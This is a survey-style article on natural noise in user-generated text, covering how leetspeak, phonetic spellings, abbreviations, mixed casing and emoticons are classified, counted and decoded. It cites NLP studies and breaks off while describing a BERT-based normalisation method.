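# Natural noise in user-generated text beyond misspellings: leetspeak, phonetic spelling, abbreviations and mixed casing

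## What natural noise is and where it comes from

Natural noise is a term from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. It covers the departures from standard written form that people produce themselves, by accident or by choice. Most of it turns up in user-generated text, meaning text that ordinary users type without editing, such as posts, chat messages and the prompts they send to a language model. Misspellings are the best-studied part of it, but a single chat message can hold a good deal more:

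> OMG gr8 game n00b, im comin 2moro :) pls dont b L8

An editor might print this as "Oh my God, great game, noob. I'm coming tomorrow. Please don't be late", though no word is an obvious replacement for the smiley. Of the twelve items in the message, only "game" has its dictionary form, and the table lists the other eleven. Its last column gives the edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another, ignoring case.

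| As typed | Standard form | What the writer did | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMG | oh my God | kept the initials of a phrase | 6 |
| gr8 | great | used a digit for its sound | 3 |
| n00b | noob, from "newbie" | used digits for their shape | 2 |
| im | I'm | left out the apostrophe and the capital | 1 |
| comin | coming | left off the "g", as in casual speech | 1 |
| 2moro | tomorrow | used a digit for its sound and dropped letters | 4 |
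| :) | none | drew a face | none |
| pls | please | dropped letters | 3 |
| dont | don't | left out the apostrophe | 1 |
| b | be | used a letter for its name | 1 |
| L8 | late | used a digit for its sound, with a stray capital | 3 |

Only the four forms one edit away from their standard form could plausibly be typing slips, and many people type those on purpose too. Others, such as "gr8", are deliberate. "OMG" is a phrasal abbreviation, the initials of a phrase used as a word. "gr8", "2moro", "b" and "L8" are phonetic spellings, "n00b" is leetspeak (digits or symbols in place of letters they look like), "pls" is a shortening and ":)" is an emoticon, a face or sign made of ordinary keyboard characters. "L8" also shows unusual casing, the pattern of capital and small letters. The writer may have used a capital because a small "l" looks like a 1.

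### Natural and synthetic noise, standard forms, normalisation

Researchers who need a lot of noisy text often create it themselves. Synthetic noise is noise that a program inserts into clean text for training or testing, for example by swapping two letters of "nice" to get "ncie". In *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the field, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) credit the distinction between natural and synthetic noise to Belinkov and Bisk (2018). They add a hybrid category, in which a program takes errors that people really made from a list and inserts them into correct sentences. They also warn that the boundary between natural and synthetic noise is not sharp, since a person could plausibly type anything that a program generates.

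The overlap is much smaller in the other direction. In *FiRo*, a paper on a system that cleans up noisy words before a model processes them, Nguyen and Chen (2023) generated synthetic noise by substituting, deleting or inserting a character, or swapping two neighbouring ones. Their program picked the characters at random and worked only within single words. It would have to make four particular edits to one word by chance to turn "tomorrow" into "2moro", and it could not shorten "oh my God" to "OMG" because that change spans three words.

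The standard form of a noisy word is its conventional spelling, such as "great" for "gr8". Lexical normalisation means replacing noisy words with their standard forms, so that "pls" becomes "please". It covers slang and other unconventional forms as well as unintentional typos, which Sperduti and Moreo describe as the main target of spelling correction.

Researchers disagree about how far text normalization should go. Eisenstein (2013), in *What to do about bad language on the internet*, found it surprisingly hard to locate a precise definition of the task. Sproat and colleagues had proposed in 2001 to replace each non-standard word with whatever word or sequence of words suits the context, so "OMG" would become three words. Han and Baldwin's 2011 labelled data allowed only one-word replacements for single words, a rule that leaves "OMG" unchanged, along with "LOL" and "imma" (for "I'm going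 to"). Some words also have more than one standard form. For example, "flvr" could be "flavor" or "flavour", and Eisenstein asks whose norm the program should follow.

### Tokens in outline

Before text reaches a language model, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are strings from a fixed list of common words and pieces of words. To build the list, developers usually start with single characters or bytes and run a program that finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds the joined pair to the list, and repeats this until there are tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Each entry has a number. The model receives only these numbers and looks up a vector for each one, a row of values it learned in training. "great" is common enough to have its own entry, but "gr8" might be split into "gr" and "8", and the numbers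 for these tokens don't show that both spellings begin with the same two letters. The model must learn the connection from examples in its training text. The exact cuts vary between tokenisers, and some models work directly on characters or bytes instead.

### Accident and choice

Linguists who study language learners distinguish errors, which come from not knowing the right form, from mistakes, which come from tiredness or carelessness. Sperduti and Moreo point out that neither concept covers deliberate departures from standard spelling. Sociolinguists do account for these, and they prefer the term "spelling variation" because they think "misspelling" implies that the writer is at fault.

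There is fairly good evidence that many of these writers know the standard forms. Eisenstein cites two studies. Drouin and Davis (2009) found no significant difference in literacy scores between people who used non-standard vocabulary in text messages and people who did not. Tagliamonte and Denis (2008) read students' instant messages and found that the students mixed formal and informal styles with a skill that requires command of both. Ignorance still plays some part. In a survey by Jones (2010), more than half of the lay respondents agreed that uncertainty about the correct spelling was a partial explanation, and the same majority agreed with "it's faster".

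The spellings of a single word can show both sources. A post on hellog, a Japanese blog about the history of English, *ソーシャルメディアと中英語の綴字のヴァリエーションは酷似している* (2023), reproduces forty social-media spellings of "tomorrow" and compares them with the equally varied spellings of Middle English. "Tommorow" and "tommarow" look like mistakes by people unsure which letter to double. Fourteen of the forty, including "2moro", begin with the digit 2, which is probably deliberate because the 2 key is not near the t.

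The difference matters because a slip carries no message, so a program that corrects "recieve" to "receive" loses nothing, whereas a chosen form may convey tone or identity. In the example message, the ":)" somewhat softens "pls dont b L8", and probably "n00b" as well. Eisenstein's example of identity is a tweet by the comedian Sarah Silverman, "Boom! Ya ur website suxx bro", which works only as criticism from a caricatured persona. Changing "bro" to "brother" may make a reader think she means a sibling.

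Writers also use unusual spellings to conceal what they are saying. *Towards a Better Understanding of Noise in Natural Language Processing* (Al Sharou, Li and Specia, 2021) gives the example of "ki11" for "kill", and Sperduti and Moreo describe misspellings that people design to get past content moderation and spam filters. In such cases the spelling may be the best clue to the writer's intent, so a system that corrects it without keeping a record loses evidence.

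The text alone does not always show whether noise is deliberate or accidental. Al Sharou and colleagues contrast "NOTED!", where the capitals add emphasis, with "SUre", where the writer held the shift key too long. "Comin" could be a missed key or a deliberate spelling of how the writer says "coming".

### Noise relative to what?

Language processing took the word "noise" from communication engineering. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) cites Claude Shannon's 1948 sense of the word, a random process that disrupts a signal, and notes that removing such noise is almost always beneficial. But little in the example message is random. People call it noisy by comparison with other text, usually the text developers used to build a system.

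*What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (Plank, 2016) argues that newswire became the standard for English largely by historical coincidence, because the *Wall Street Journal* collection of the late 1980s was available when the field turned to statistics. Plank suggests that if the field had started a couple of decades later, social media might be the norm and headlines might be considered a strange dialect. Eisenstein adds that the journalists who wrote the newswire text did not represent the public. In 1989, when the articles appeared, minorities made up 7.5% of the American print journalism workforce.

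Plank's own measurements show how much the apparent noise depends on which texts are compared. She trained a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, on the newspaper text. It labelled 97.85% of words correctly in unseen articles from the same paper, 92.26% in one sample of tweets and only 67.16% in another. In the second Twitter sample, 52% of the words were missing from the training text, against 28% in the first, so the amount of noise varies even within Twitter. Unfamiliar words don't fully explain the differences in accuracy. When Plank excluded the harder Twitter sample and her foreign-language tests, the link between missing words and accuracy was no longer significant.

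Even wording that an editor would accept can count as noise if it differs from a model's training data. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists ways in which Reddit comments deviate from the usual training data for machine translation, including "tbh" (to be honest), the French "mdr" (*mort de rire*, dying of laughter) and "I'm" for "I am". All of these appear many times in the web text used to train current language models, so for those models they may hardly be noise.

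Subramaniam and colleagues (2009), quoted by Al Sharou and colleagues, define noise as any difference in surface form between an electronic text and the "intended, correct or original text". When a scanned page has misread letters, the intended, correct and original text are usually the same. The definition is harder to apply to "gr8", because the writer intended that spelling and typed it originally, but it is not the dictionary spelling.

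Al Sharou and colleagues define noise by its effect. Harmful noise is unwanted disturbance that damages the meaning or the system's performance, or that serves no purpose. Useful noise is non-standard content that carries meaning the task needs. The same ":)" is useful to a program that judges sentiment and perhaps useless to one that sorts messages by topic. This definition fits forms that writers choose deliberately far better, but nobody can say whether a form is harmful until they have fixed the task, and often not until they have tried the system with and without it. The broader usage, which treats natural noise as a neutral label for any departure from standard form that a person produced, is more practical for describing a message before anyone has picked a task.

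### Origins

Leetspeak comes from the bulletin board systems of the 1980s, computers that users dialled into by modem to read messages and fetch files. Users with "elite" status on a board could enter folders, games and chat rooms that were closed to ordinary callers, and "leet" is a respelling of "elite" that drops the first vowel. The reason for replacing letters with digits is less certain. One theory is that users wanted to get words such as "hacking" past the operators' text filters. The spelling also became a sign of membership, and users called people who had not earned that membership "n00bs".

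Texting shorthand developed under a 160-character limit set by Friedhelm Hillebrand, a communications researcher in Bonn. In 1985 he typed out random sentences and questions, counted the characters, and found that nearly all of them came in under 160, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why text messages are limited to 160 characters* (2009). The spare radio channel his group wanted to use held only 128 characters at first, and the engineers made room for another 32 partly by reducing the set of symbols. Typing was also slow, because early keypads put several letters on each number key and a single letter could take three or four taps.

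The length limit on text messages only partly explains these spellings. Crystal, in *TXT, NEl?*, calls rebus abbreviation, the mixing of letters and digits in "2day" or "l8r", the chief characteristic of texting, but notes that it also appears in other electronic writing. His newspaper article *2b or not 2b?* (2008) defends texting against the charge that it ruins the language. In a passage quoted in *Txtng is gd 4 lrng* on downes.ca, he says that chatroom users had many of texting's features before mobile phones arrived, and that some go back a hundred years or more. Admiral John Fisher, for example, used "OMG" in a letter to Winston Churchill in 1917.

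Eisenstein tested whether people shorten words to fit a length limit, using a million English tweets from when Twitter allowed 140 characters. If they did, short forms should appear mostly in messages near the limit. Instead, all five shortenings he examined appeared in messages that were, on average, well under the limit and shorter than those with the full words. Messages with "goin" averaged 72.2 characters and messages with "going" 82.7; for "bout" and "about" the averages were 74.5 and 88.9. He allows that the limit may still have made short forms habitual or respectable, but something else must explain why a writer uses them in one message and not in the next.

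On 19 September 1982, Scott Fahlman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed on a campus bulletin board that people mark jokes with the emoticon ":-)". He added that, since jokes were so common there, people could perhaps mark serious posts with ":-(" instead. Carnegie Mellon University's *Smiley is no joke* reprints the proposal. The message was missing until 2002, when Jeff Baird retrieved it from a backup tape, according to self-issued.info. In ABC News' *Happy Birthday, Emoticon* (2011), Fahlman says he was probably not the first to type those characters, but his suggestion was the one that took hold.

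### Beyond misspellings

Nguyen and Chen state as a limitation of their own work that it deals with realistic misspellings while natural noise includes other types. Handling those, they write, would mean building more visual, phonemic and linguistic knowledge into models. They offer these types as examples, not as a complete inventory:

- emoticons, such as "<3", a heart on its side;
- abbreviations, such as "lol";
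- wordplay with phonetic spelling, for which they elsewhere give "gr8";
- mixed casing, as in "so COOOOL", which also repeats a letter;
- "LEET words", with "R34D1NG" and "b4" as the examples, although "b4" depends on the sound of the digit and not on its shape.

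## Classifying and counting the noise in user messages

Nguyen and Chen's list gives examples of natural noise, but a team needs categories that cover every noisy word to measure how much of each kind its system receives. Van der Goot, van Noord and van Noord (2018) proposed fourteen categories in *A Taxonomy for In-depth Evaluation of Normalization for User Generated Content* to see which kinds of noise their normalisation program, MoNoise, failed to correct.

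Van der Goot and colleagues worked on LexNorm2015, a public collection of tweets in which annotators had already replaced noisy words with their standard forms. According to their slides, the part they labelled had 2,950 tweets and 44,385 words, and the annotators had replaced 8.9% of those words. Many replacements recur, so the researchers labelled each different pair of noisy and standard forms only once, which left 1,204 pairs.

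### The fourteen categories

The main division is between unintentional and intentional noise, because a language system may need to handle the two differently.

| Group | Category | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | 1. Typographical error | spirite → spirit, throwg → throw |
| Unintentional | 2. Missing apostrophe | im → I'm, yall → y'all |
| Unintentional | 3. Spelling error | dieing → dying, theirselves → themselves |
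| Unintentional | 4. Split | pre order → preorder, screen shot → screenshot |
| Unintentional | 5. Merge | alot → a lot, nomore → no more |
| Intentional | 6. Phrasal abbreviation | lol → laughing out loud, idk → I don't know |
| Intentional | 7. Repetition | soooo → so, weiiiiird → weird |
| Intentional | 8. Shortening, vowels | pls → please, wrked → worked |
| Intentional | 9. Shortening, end | congrats → congratulations, favs → favorites |
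| Intentional | 10. Shortening, other | talkn → talking, smth → something |
| Intentional | 11. Phonetic transformation | hackd → hacked, rizky → risky |
| Intentional | 12. Regular transformation | foolin → fooling, wateva → whatever |
| Intentional | 13. Slang | cuz → because, fina → going to |
| Neither | 14. Unknown | skepta → sunglasses, putos → photos |

In a phonetic transformation, a letter or digit stands for its own sound or replaces a letter that sounds similar. A regular transformation changes a word's ending in a way that works for many other words, such as "-in" for "-ing" or "-a" for "-er". "Unknown" is for tweets the annotator could not understand and for replacements they thought were wrong.

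Many words fit more than one category, so the annotators followed rules for the doubtful cases:

- If a word might be a typing slip and differs from its standard form by one character, it counts as a typographical error.
- To tell a spelling error from a typographical one, the annotator asks whether the sender would make the same mistake when sending the message again.
- A single extra letter is enough for repetition, but "lololol" counts as a phrasal abbreviation because the abbreviation says more about the meaning than the repetition does.
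- "Cuz" counts as slang and not as a regular transformation, because writers can't apply the same change to other words.
- For anything else, such as "diffffff" for "different", the annotator picks the category that best describes the change.

The rules make the labels more consistent, but some results are odd. "Pls" counts as a shortening, while "plz" counts as slang. "Favourite" counts as a spelling error because the standard forms are American. The researchers acknowledge that "L o v e" is deliberate, but it is labelled "split", along with accidental splits. All missing apostrophes also count as unintentional, although many people leave them out on purpose. The totals for the two main groups are therefore a poor measure of how much of the noise is deliberate.

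Most of the replacements were intentional and word-for-word (categories 7 to 12), and about half of these were phonetic. Phrasal abbreviations and missing apostrophes were also common. No category made up more than about 2% of all the words in the tweets.

### How far annotators agree

One annotator labelled all 1,204 pairs and another labelled a random 150 of them. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes pick the same category by chance:

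κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of pairs on which the annotators agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each used each category. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers obtained a kappa of 0.807, which they describe as near perfect. If chance agreement were 15%, for example, this kappa would mean the annotators agreed on about 84% of the pairs.

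The most common disagreement, between slang and shortened vowels, occurred only three times. Other cases in the slides include "wearr", which could be a typing slip or a repetition, and "gf", which could be a phrasal abbreviation or a shortening of the single word "girlfriend".

These annotators had an easier job than someone starting from raw messages, because they already knew which words were noisy and what the standard forms were. *Multimodular Text Normalization of Dutch User-Generated Content* (Schulz, De Pauw and colleagues, 2016) compares two people's complete corrections of the same Dutch text messages. The corrections matched each other on 96.7% of words, but most words needed no change, and the uncorrected text already matched the corrected text on 83.9%. The two annotators disagreed on about 3% of words when only about 16% needed correcting, or roughly one disagreement for every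 five corrections. A team that counts noise should check whether its annotators find the same noisy words, as well as whether they label them the same way.

### What the categories leave out

The 2018 categories don't cover casing, because the LexNorm2015 annotators did not correct capitals. They don't cover emoticons either, since an emoticon has no standard form to pair it with. In one tweet from the slides, "I mis bein antisocial :(", the annotators corrected "mis" and "bein" but left the emoticon unchanged.

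Other lists fill only some of these gaps. *Normalizing Text using Language Modelling based on Phonetics and String Similarity* (Doshi, Gandhi and colleagues, 2020) lists eight features of texting language, including irregular capitals ("mR barack obAMa") and extra punctuation ("why????"). The eight do not include emoticons, which the paper's program treats as ordinary punctuation. Baldwin and Li (2015), in *An In-depth Analysis of the Effect of Text Normalization in Social Media*, considered a separate category for emoticons but decided that the tweets they studied contained too few.

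Leetspeak doesn't fit well into these categories. The phonetic category covers "b4" but not "R34D1NG", which would probably count as slang under the 2018 rules, because slang includes every transformation that doesn't fit another category. A word with only one changed character, such as "h4cked", could count as a typographical error if the annotator was in doubt. Counts by category therefore can't measure how much leetspeak a system receives.

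The table below extends the taxonomy to cover these forms. It groups them by how the writer derives them, because an annotator can usually see that in the text but often has to guess the writer's intention. Annotators can record intention separately as "deliberate", "accidental" or "unclear".

| How the writer derives the form | Does a standard form exist? | What a replacement loses |
|---|---|---|
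| Look: R34D1NG, n00b | Usually, though "n00b" leads only to "noob", which is slang itself | A sign of group membership, or evidence that the writer wanted to avoid a filter |
| Sound: gr8, b, rizky, comin | Yes | Casual tone and sometimes the writer's pronunciation |
| Omission: pls, congrats, dont | Yes | Usually little beyond casual tone |
| Initials: lol, idk | Yes, a phrase, but the writer may not mean it literally | Tone, especially with "lol" |
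| Repetition: soooo, hahahaha, why???? | Yes for "soooo" and "why????", but laughter has no fixed length | Emphasis |
| Case: NOTED, mR barack obAMa | Yes, the same letters in the usual case | Emphasis if the capitals are deliberate, otherwise nothing |
| Picture: :), <3 | No | The whole sign, and often the tone of the sentence |
| New word: fina, wifey | Sometimes | Dialect or identity |
| Slip: throwg, alot, screen shot | Yes | Usually nothing |

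Van der Goot and colleagues note that someone who types "lol" may not mean "laughing out loud", and they suggest that developers could use the categories to remove such pairs of initials and expansions from training data. Baldwin and Li's annotators deleted "lol" instead of expanding it.

### Labelling the example message

The next table applies both sets of categories to the message from the previous section, "OMG gr8 game n00b, im comin 2moro :) pls dont b L8".

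| As typed | 2018 category | How the writer derived it |
|---|---|---|
| OMG | Phrasal abbreviation | Initials |
| gr8 | Phonetic transformation | Sound |
| game | None | Standard form |
| n00b | Slang | Look, applied to a new word |
| im | Missing apostrophe | Omission and case |
| comin | Regular transformation | Sound, or possibly a slip |
| 2moro | Phonetic transformation | Sound and omission |
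| :) | None | Picture |
| pls | Shortening, vowels | Omission |
| dont | Missing apostrophe | Omission |
| b | Phonetic transformation, or shortening of the end | Sound, or omission |
| L8 | Phonetic transformation | Sound and case |

Some of these words need two labels because the writer changed them in two ways. For example, a program that lowercases all text would turn "L8" into "l8" but would still need to convert "l8" to "late". An annotator limited to one label would have to leave out either the casing or the phonetic spelling.

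The two labels for "b" are alternative explanations, since the writer may have used the letter for the sound of its name or left out the "e". Annotators need a rule for such cases, such as counting a single letter as a sound spelling whenever its name sounds like the whole word. The guidelines should also say that the percentages can add up to more than the total share of noisy words, since one word can count in several categories.

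### Why published noise rates differ

Annotators can report different noise rates for the same message. Nine of its twelve items are noisy if they allow only one-word replacements, ten if they also expand "OMG", and eleven if they also count the emoticon.

Published rates differ for similar reasons. In LexNorm2015, annotators replaced 9.1% of 73,806 words. The rate was 28.7% in Baldwin and Li's tweets and 3.3% in Foreebank, a collection of customer-support forum posts. All three figures come from a comparison by van der Goot and colleagues.

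Baldwin and Li took 600 random tweets from early 2011, replaced any non-English ones with English tweets, and paid two contractors to rewrite them in formal, fully grammatical English. The contractors corrected capitals and punctuation, added missing words such as "the" or "I", and deleted hashtags the sentence did not need. Of the 3,411 edits, 634 changed only capitals, 993 added something and 621 removed something. Only 851 replaced a word with a different word, and some of those expanded ordinary contractions such as "don't".

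Those 851 replacements amount to 7.8% of the 10,897 words and punctuation marks that users typed. Baldwin and Li's annotators also deleted 172 interjections and laughter words, including "lol", which LexNorm2015 counts as a replacement. Adding these brings the share to 9.4%, close to the LexNorm2015 figure. This rough comparison suggests that most of the difference between 9.1% and 28.7% comes from the rules rather than the tweets.

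The rate is low in the support forums because people wrote more formally there, not because of the annotation rules. The Foreebank annotators should have found more to correct than the LexNorm2015 annotators, because they also corrected capitals and punctuation and made changes that went beyond single words.

How text is divided into words also affects the counts. Van der Goot (2019), in *An In-depth Analysis of the Effect of Lexical Normalization*, applied the 2018 categories, plus one for informal contractions such as "gonna", to another set of tweets. This time 18.2% of the words had a replacement. In his data, some contractions were split into two words with the same label, so one missing apostrophe could count twice. Phrasal abbreviations almost disappeared, with 2 cases among about 4,600 words, because the original annotators had replaced single words only with single words. The largest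 category, at 4.06% of words, was the one that includes "2" for "to" and "u" for "you". The table gives its count as 18, but the percentages and the other counts imply 186.

The kind of noise also depends on where people write. Schulz and colleagues counted the characters that annotators had to insert, delete, substitute or swap to turn Dutch messages into standard Dutch. Dividing their totals by the number of words and punctuation marks gives these rates:

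| Source | Insertions per 100 words | Deletions per 100 words | All changes per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 25.7 | 4.3 | 34.8 |
| Social network posts | 16.2 | 20.5 | 42.3 |
| Tweets about a television show | 10.4 | 3.7 | 16.7 |

Insertions mostly restore letters that writers left out, and deletions mostly remove repeated ones. The texters dropped letters, while the social network users stretched words such as "schatjeeeee" (a drawn-out "darling"). A word stretched by ten letters needs ten deletions, so these numbers don't measure the share of noisy words.

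Some authors use the share of words missing from a dictionary instead. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) cites a 2013 measurement in which about a quarter of the words on Twitter were missing, but so were 17% of the words in edited English. Names and technical terms are often missing from dictionaries, so this measure overstates noise. It also leaves out noisy forms that happen to be dictionary words, such as "wit" for "with".

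### Messages to chat assistants

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted phonetic spellings, abbreviations, leetspeak, unusual casing and emoticons separately in messages to chat assistants. The closest figures cover errors or general style:

- *WaLLM* (2025) describes a question-answering assistant on WhatsApp. Its researchers examined about 360 messages that users had written themselves and found spelling errors in 9%. Just 6% of the users had sent 80% of the messages, so a few people's habits could strongly affect the result.
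- *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) reports grammatical errors in 15.5% of students' questions. These errors include typing mistakes, badly formed sentences and pasted code without a clear question.
- Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, used a language model to label 718 requests that programmers had sent to coding agents, and it classed 86.8% as casual. But casual writing can have standard spelling. Their own illustration of a short user request, "this crashes on empty input—fix it", has no misspelled or abbreviated words.

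Older counts of noise in conversations between people may not apply to chat assistants. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality than messages to language-model assistants, and 5.3% higher for grammar. A company that counted noise in its old customer-service chats might therefore underestimate how much its new assistant will receive.

Researchers who build simulated users, programs that play the customer in chatbot tests, also need to know how people type. *TRACER* (2026) describes typos and colloquial punctuation as common in real customer-service dialogues. *SimulatorArena* (2025) describes each real user's spelling, punctuation and capitalisation habits so that a model can imitate them. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) counts possible errors in user messages with a grammar checker, although an error count can't distinguish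 "gr8" from "graet". In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the instructions for one simulated user call for frequent typos and phonetic shortcuts, as in "can u fix ths".

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* shows how little recent data there is. It uses 30% synthetic noise as a realistic level for 2026, partly because a 2014 study found non-standard spellings in about a quarter of the words in text messages. Predictive keyboards and automatic correction have spread since many of those messages were written, so the rate today could be quite different.

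### How to count the noise in a deployed system

Since published rates vary so much, a team that runs a chat assistant should count the noise in its own messages. Collections that researchers built for testing are no substitute. MTNT, for example, the set of noisy social media text for machine translation in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, can't show how often such text reaches a particular system. A count takes four steps:

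1. **Choose the messages and the unit.** The team might choose all messages that users typed in one month. It should remove text that users did not type, as Kim and colleagues did with pasted model output, and keep the original characters, because a log in small letters has lost all casing. It must also decide whether to count noisy words or messages with at least one noisy word. If 3% of words were noisy and the noise fell at random, about 31% of twelve-word messages would contain some.
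2. **Draw a random sample.** Searching the logs for "lol" or "gr8" finds useful examples, but it misses forms nobody thought to search for and gives no overall rate.
3. **Use two annotators.** Both label the same first batch of perhaps 200 messages without seeing each other's answers. The team then calculates kappa for each category, discusses the disagreements and rewrites unclear rules. Ideally both annotators also label the remaining messages. For rare categories the team should report the number of disagreements as well, because one or two cases can change kappa a great deal.
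4. **Calculate a rate and an interval for each category.** The interval shows how far the rate in the sample might be from the rate in all the messages.

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 randomly chosen messages contain a phonetic spelling, a rate of 3%. Wilson's formula gives a suitable 95% interval even when the rate is low:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the rate in the sample (0.03), n is the number of messages (1,000), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 2.1% to 4.3%. If the team repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many messages. For example, 120 out of 4,000 gives about 2.5% to 3.6%.

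A sample can miss rare forms. If none of the 1,000 messages contains leetspeak, the interval still runs from 0% to about 0.4%. On a service that receives a million messages a day, that allows for almost 4,000 with leetspeak.

The formula also assumes that the messages are independent, which is unlikely if many come from the same people. Someone who types "gr8" once will probably type it again. If each person in the sample wrote ten of the messages, and the correlation between messages from the same person is 0.2, the 1,000 messages carry about as much information as 357 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 1.7% to 5.3%. A team can avoid the problem by choosing users at random and taking one random message from each, but this gives every user equal weight, however many messages they send.

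## Working out what leetspeak, phonetic spellings and abbreviations stand for

A program that recovers the standard form of a noisy word usually works in two steps. It first generates candidates, meaning the words or phrases that the form could stand for. It then ranks them by how well each one fits both the form and the surrounding text. Many programs rank with a product of two probabilities:

score(c) = P(c | context) × P(w | c)

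Here w is what the writer typed and c is a candidate. P(c | context) is the probability of finding c in that position, and P(w | c) is the probability that someone who means c will type w.

The form "wld", for example, could stand for "would" or "wild". Suppose people type "wld" for 2% of their uses of "would" and 1% of their uses of "wild". In "it wld help", a language model might give "would" a probability of 0.2 and "wild" a probability of 0.00001. Multiplying these by the typing rates gives scores of 0.004 for "would" and 0.0000001 for "wild", so "would" has the higher score. In "a wld animal", the model might give "would" 0.00001 and "wild" 0.01, and "wild" then has the higher score, at 0.0001 to 0.0000002.

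Simpler tools ignore the context. The free spelling program pyspellchecker uses the overall frequency of c in place of the first probability (Ye, Le and Lee, *NoisyHate*, 2023), so it would choose the same word for "wld" in both sentences.

A program can't choose the right word if it's missing from the candidate list, so building the list matters as much as scoring it. The list should also include the form as typed, because many odd-looking strings are already correct. Otherwise, the methods for leetspeak, phonetic spellings and abbreviations differ mainly in how a program finds the candidates.

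### Leetspeak

To decode leetspeak, a program needs a dictionary and a substitution table, which lists the possible readings of each digit or symbol. A small table might look like this:

| Character | Possible readings |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3, E |
| 4 | 4, A, "for" |
| 1 | 1, I, L |

With this table, "R34D1NG" has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 readings, including "R3AD1NG", "READLNG", "REFORDING" and "READING". Checking them against an English dictionary leaves only "reading".

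Each ambiguous character multiplies the number of possible strings. "M4T3R14L" has 54 readings with the same table, and a fuller table would allow more. For example, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) also replaced "b" with "6" when they created leetspeak for a robustness test in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*. A decoder can avoid building every string by working from left to right and dropping any beginning that starts no dictionary word. No common word begins with "readl", so the decoder can drop "READLNG" at that point.

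Some strings have more than one possible reading. "FA1L" could be "fail" or "fall", depending on the context. Others can be decoded only if the dictionary includes slang, as with "n00b", which becomes "noob". Decoding can also change a string that was already correct. "A1" is a road and a paper size, but the table also turns it into "AI". Similarly, "1337" can be a spelling of "leet" or an ordinary number.

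### How people read leetspeak

People do not need an explicit table of substitutions to read leetspeak. Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras (2008), in *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, tested whether leetspeak helps readers recognise a word without a sentence for context. They recruited 28 Spanish-speaking students for one experiment and 24 for another, none of whom knew leetspeak.

In each trial, a row of hash marks appeared for half a second, followed by a string of characters (the prime) for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for the students to notice. A target such as "MATERIAL" then appeared, and the students pressed a button to say whether it was a real word. The targets were 240 Spanish words and 240 invented ones. Students answered faster when the prime helped them recognise the target. The table gives the average response times for real words in milliseconds.

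| Prime shown before "MATERIAL" | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same word | 651 | 558 |
| Digits that look like the letters (M4T3R14L) | 655 | 563 |
| Symbols that look like the letters, such as € for E | 649 | 556 |
| Other letters (MOTURUOL) | 668 | 607 |
| Digits that do not look like the letters (M6T2R76L) | not tested | 599 |
| Symbols that do not look like the letters | not tested | 581 |

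The leetspeak prime worked almost as well as the word itself, and the differences of 4 and 5 milliseconds were not statistically significant. In the second experiment, students answered 36 milliseconds faster after "M4T3R14L" than after "M6T2R76L", so the benefit came from the shapes of the digits. Symbols that resembled letters worked just as well, which suggests the numerical values of the digits did not matter.

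Perea and colleagues suggested that a reader's knowledge of whole words feeds back and corrects the shapes. Kinoshita and Lagoutaris dispute this in *Priming by NUMB3R5 Does Not Involve Top-Down Feedback*, because they found as much priming for single letters, where there is no word to produce feedback, as for three-letter words. The dispute is about the mechanism, and later work supports the basic finding. *Processing visual words with numbers* (2014) measured electrical responses in the brain to forms such as "T4BL3" and reports evidence that readers also access the meaning of these words.

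We can learn little about machines from the experiments, because the students could see the characters. A language model receives only token numbers, which don't encode that "3" looks more like "E" than like "Q", so it may fail on a word that almost any reader would recognise.

The evidence about people is also limited, because the students saw only single words and only the letters A, E, I and S were replaced. Perea and colleagues add that the effect might be much weaker for words made only of digits or with several digits in a row.

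### Phonetic spelling

For a phonetic spelling, the program first replaces each digit or single letter with the sound of its name. "8" becomes "ate", "2" becomes "to" and "b" becomes "be". This turns "2moro" into "tomoro", which a dictionary check would reject, and "gr8" into "grate", which it would wrongly accept. So the program also needs a way to find other words that sound like the result.

Sound codes give similar-sounding words the same short code. Soundex, which dates from the early twentieth century, keeps the first letter of a word, drops the later vowels along with "h", "w" and "y", and gives similar consonants the same number, such as 5 for both "m" and "n". It then pads the code with zeros or cuts it to four characters. "Tomorrow" and "tomoro" both become T560.

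Metaphone, a later method, uses rules about English spelling. It codes "ph" as F, so "phone" and "fone" both become FN. Soundex keeps the first letter, so it gives them different codes, P500 and F500.

These codes have several weaknesses:

- **They group too many words together.** In Metaphone, "tomorrow", "timer", "tamer" and "tumour" are all TMR. "Great" has the same code as "grate", "greet", "greed" and "grade".
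- **They can miss spellings based on a different pronunciation.** Someone who types "wit" for "with" or "d" for "the" is writing a "t" or "d" sound where standard English has "th". Metaphone gives "th" its own symbol, so neither pair matches.
- **They largely ignore vowels.** Ye and colleagues found that a program with a customised version of Soundex treated "maim" and "mam" as variants of each other. Both are M500 in the standard version.
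- **They depend on the language.** Metaphone's rules are for English, and even there they can't tell whether a writer meant a digit as a sound, a shape or a number.

A sound code is therefore better for finding candidates than for choosing between them. Doshi and colleagues combine it with two other kinds of evidence. Their program hides the noisy word and asks BERT, a language model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides, for its 5,000 most likely words in that position. It then scores each one in three ways:

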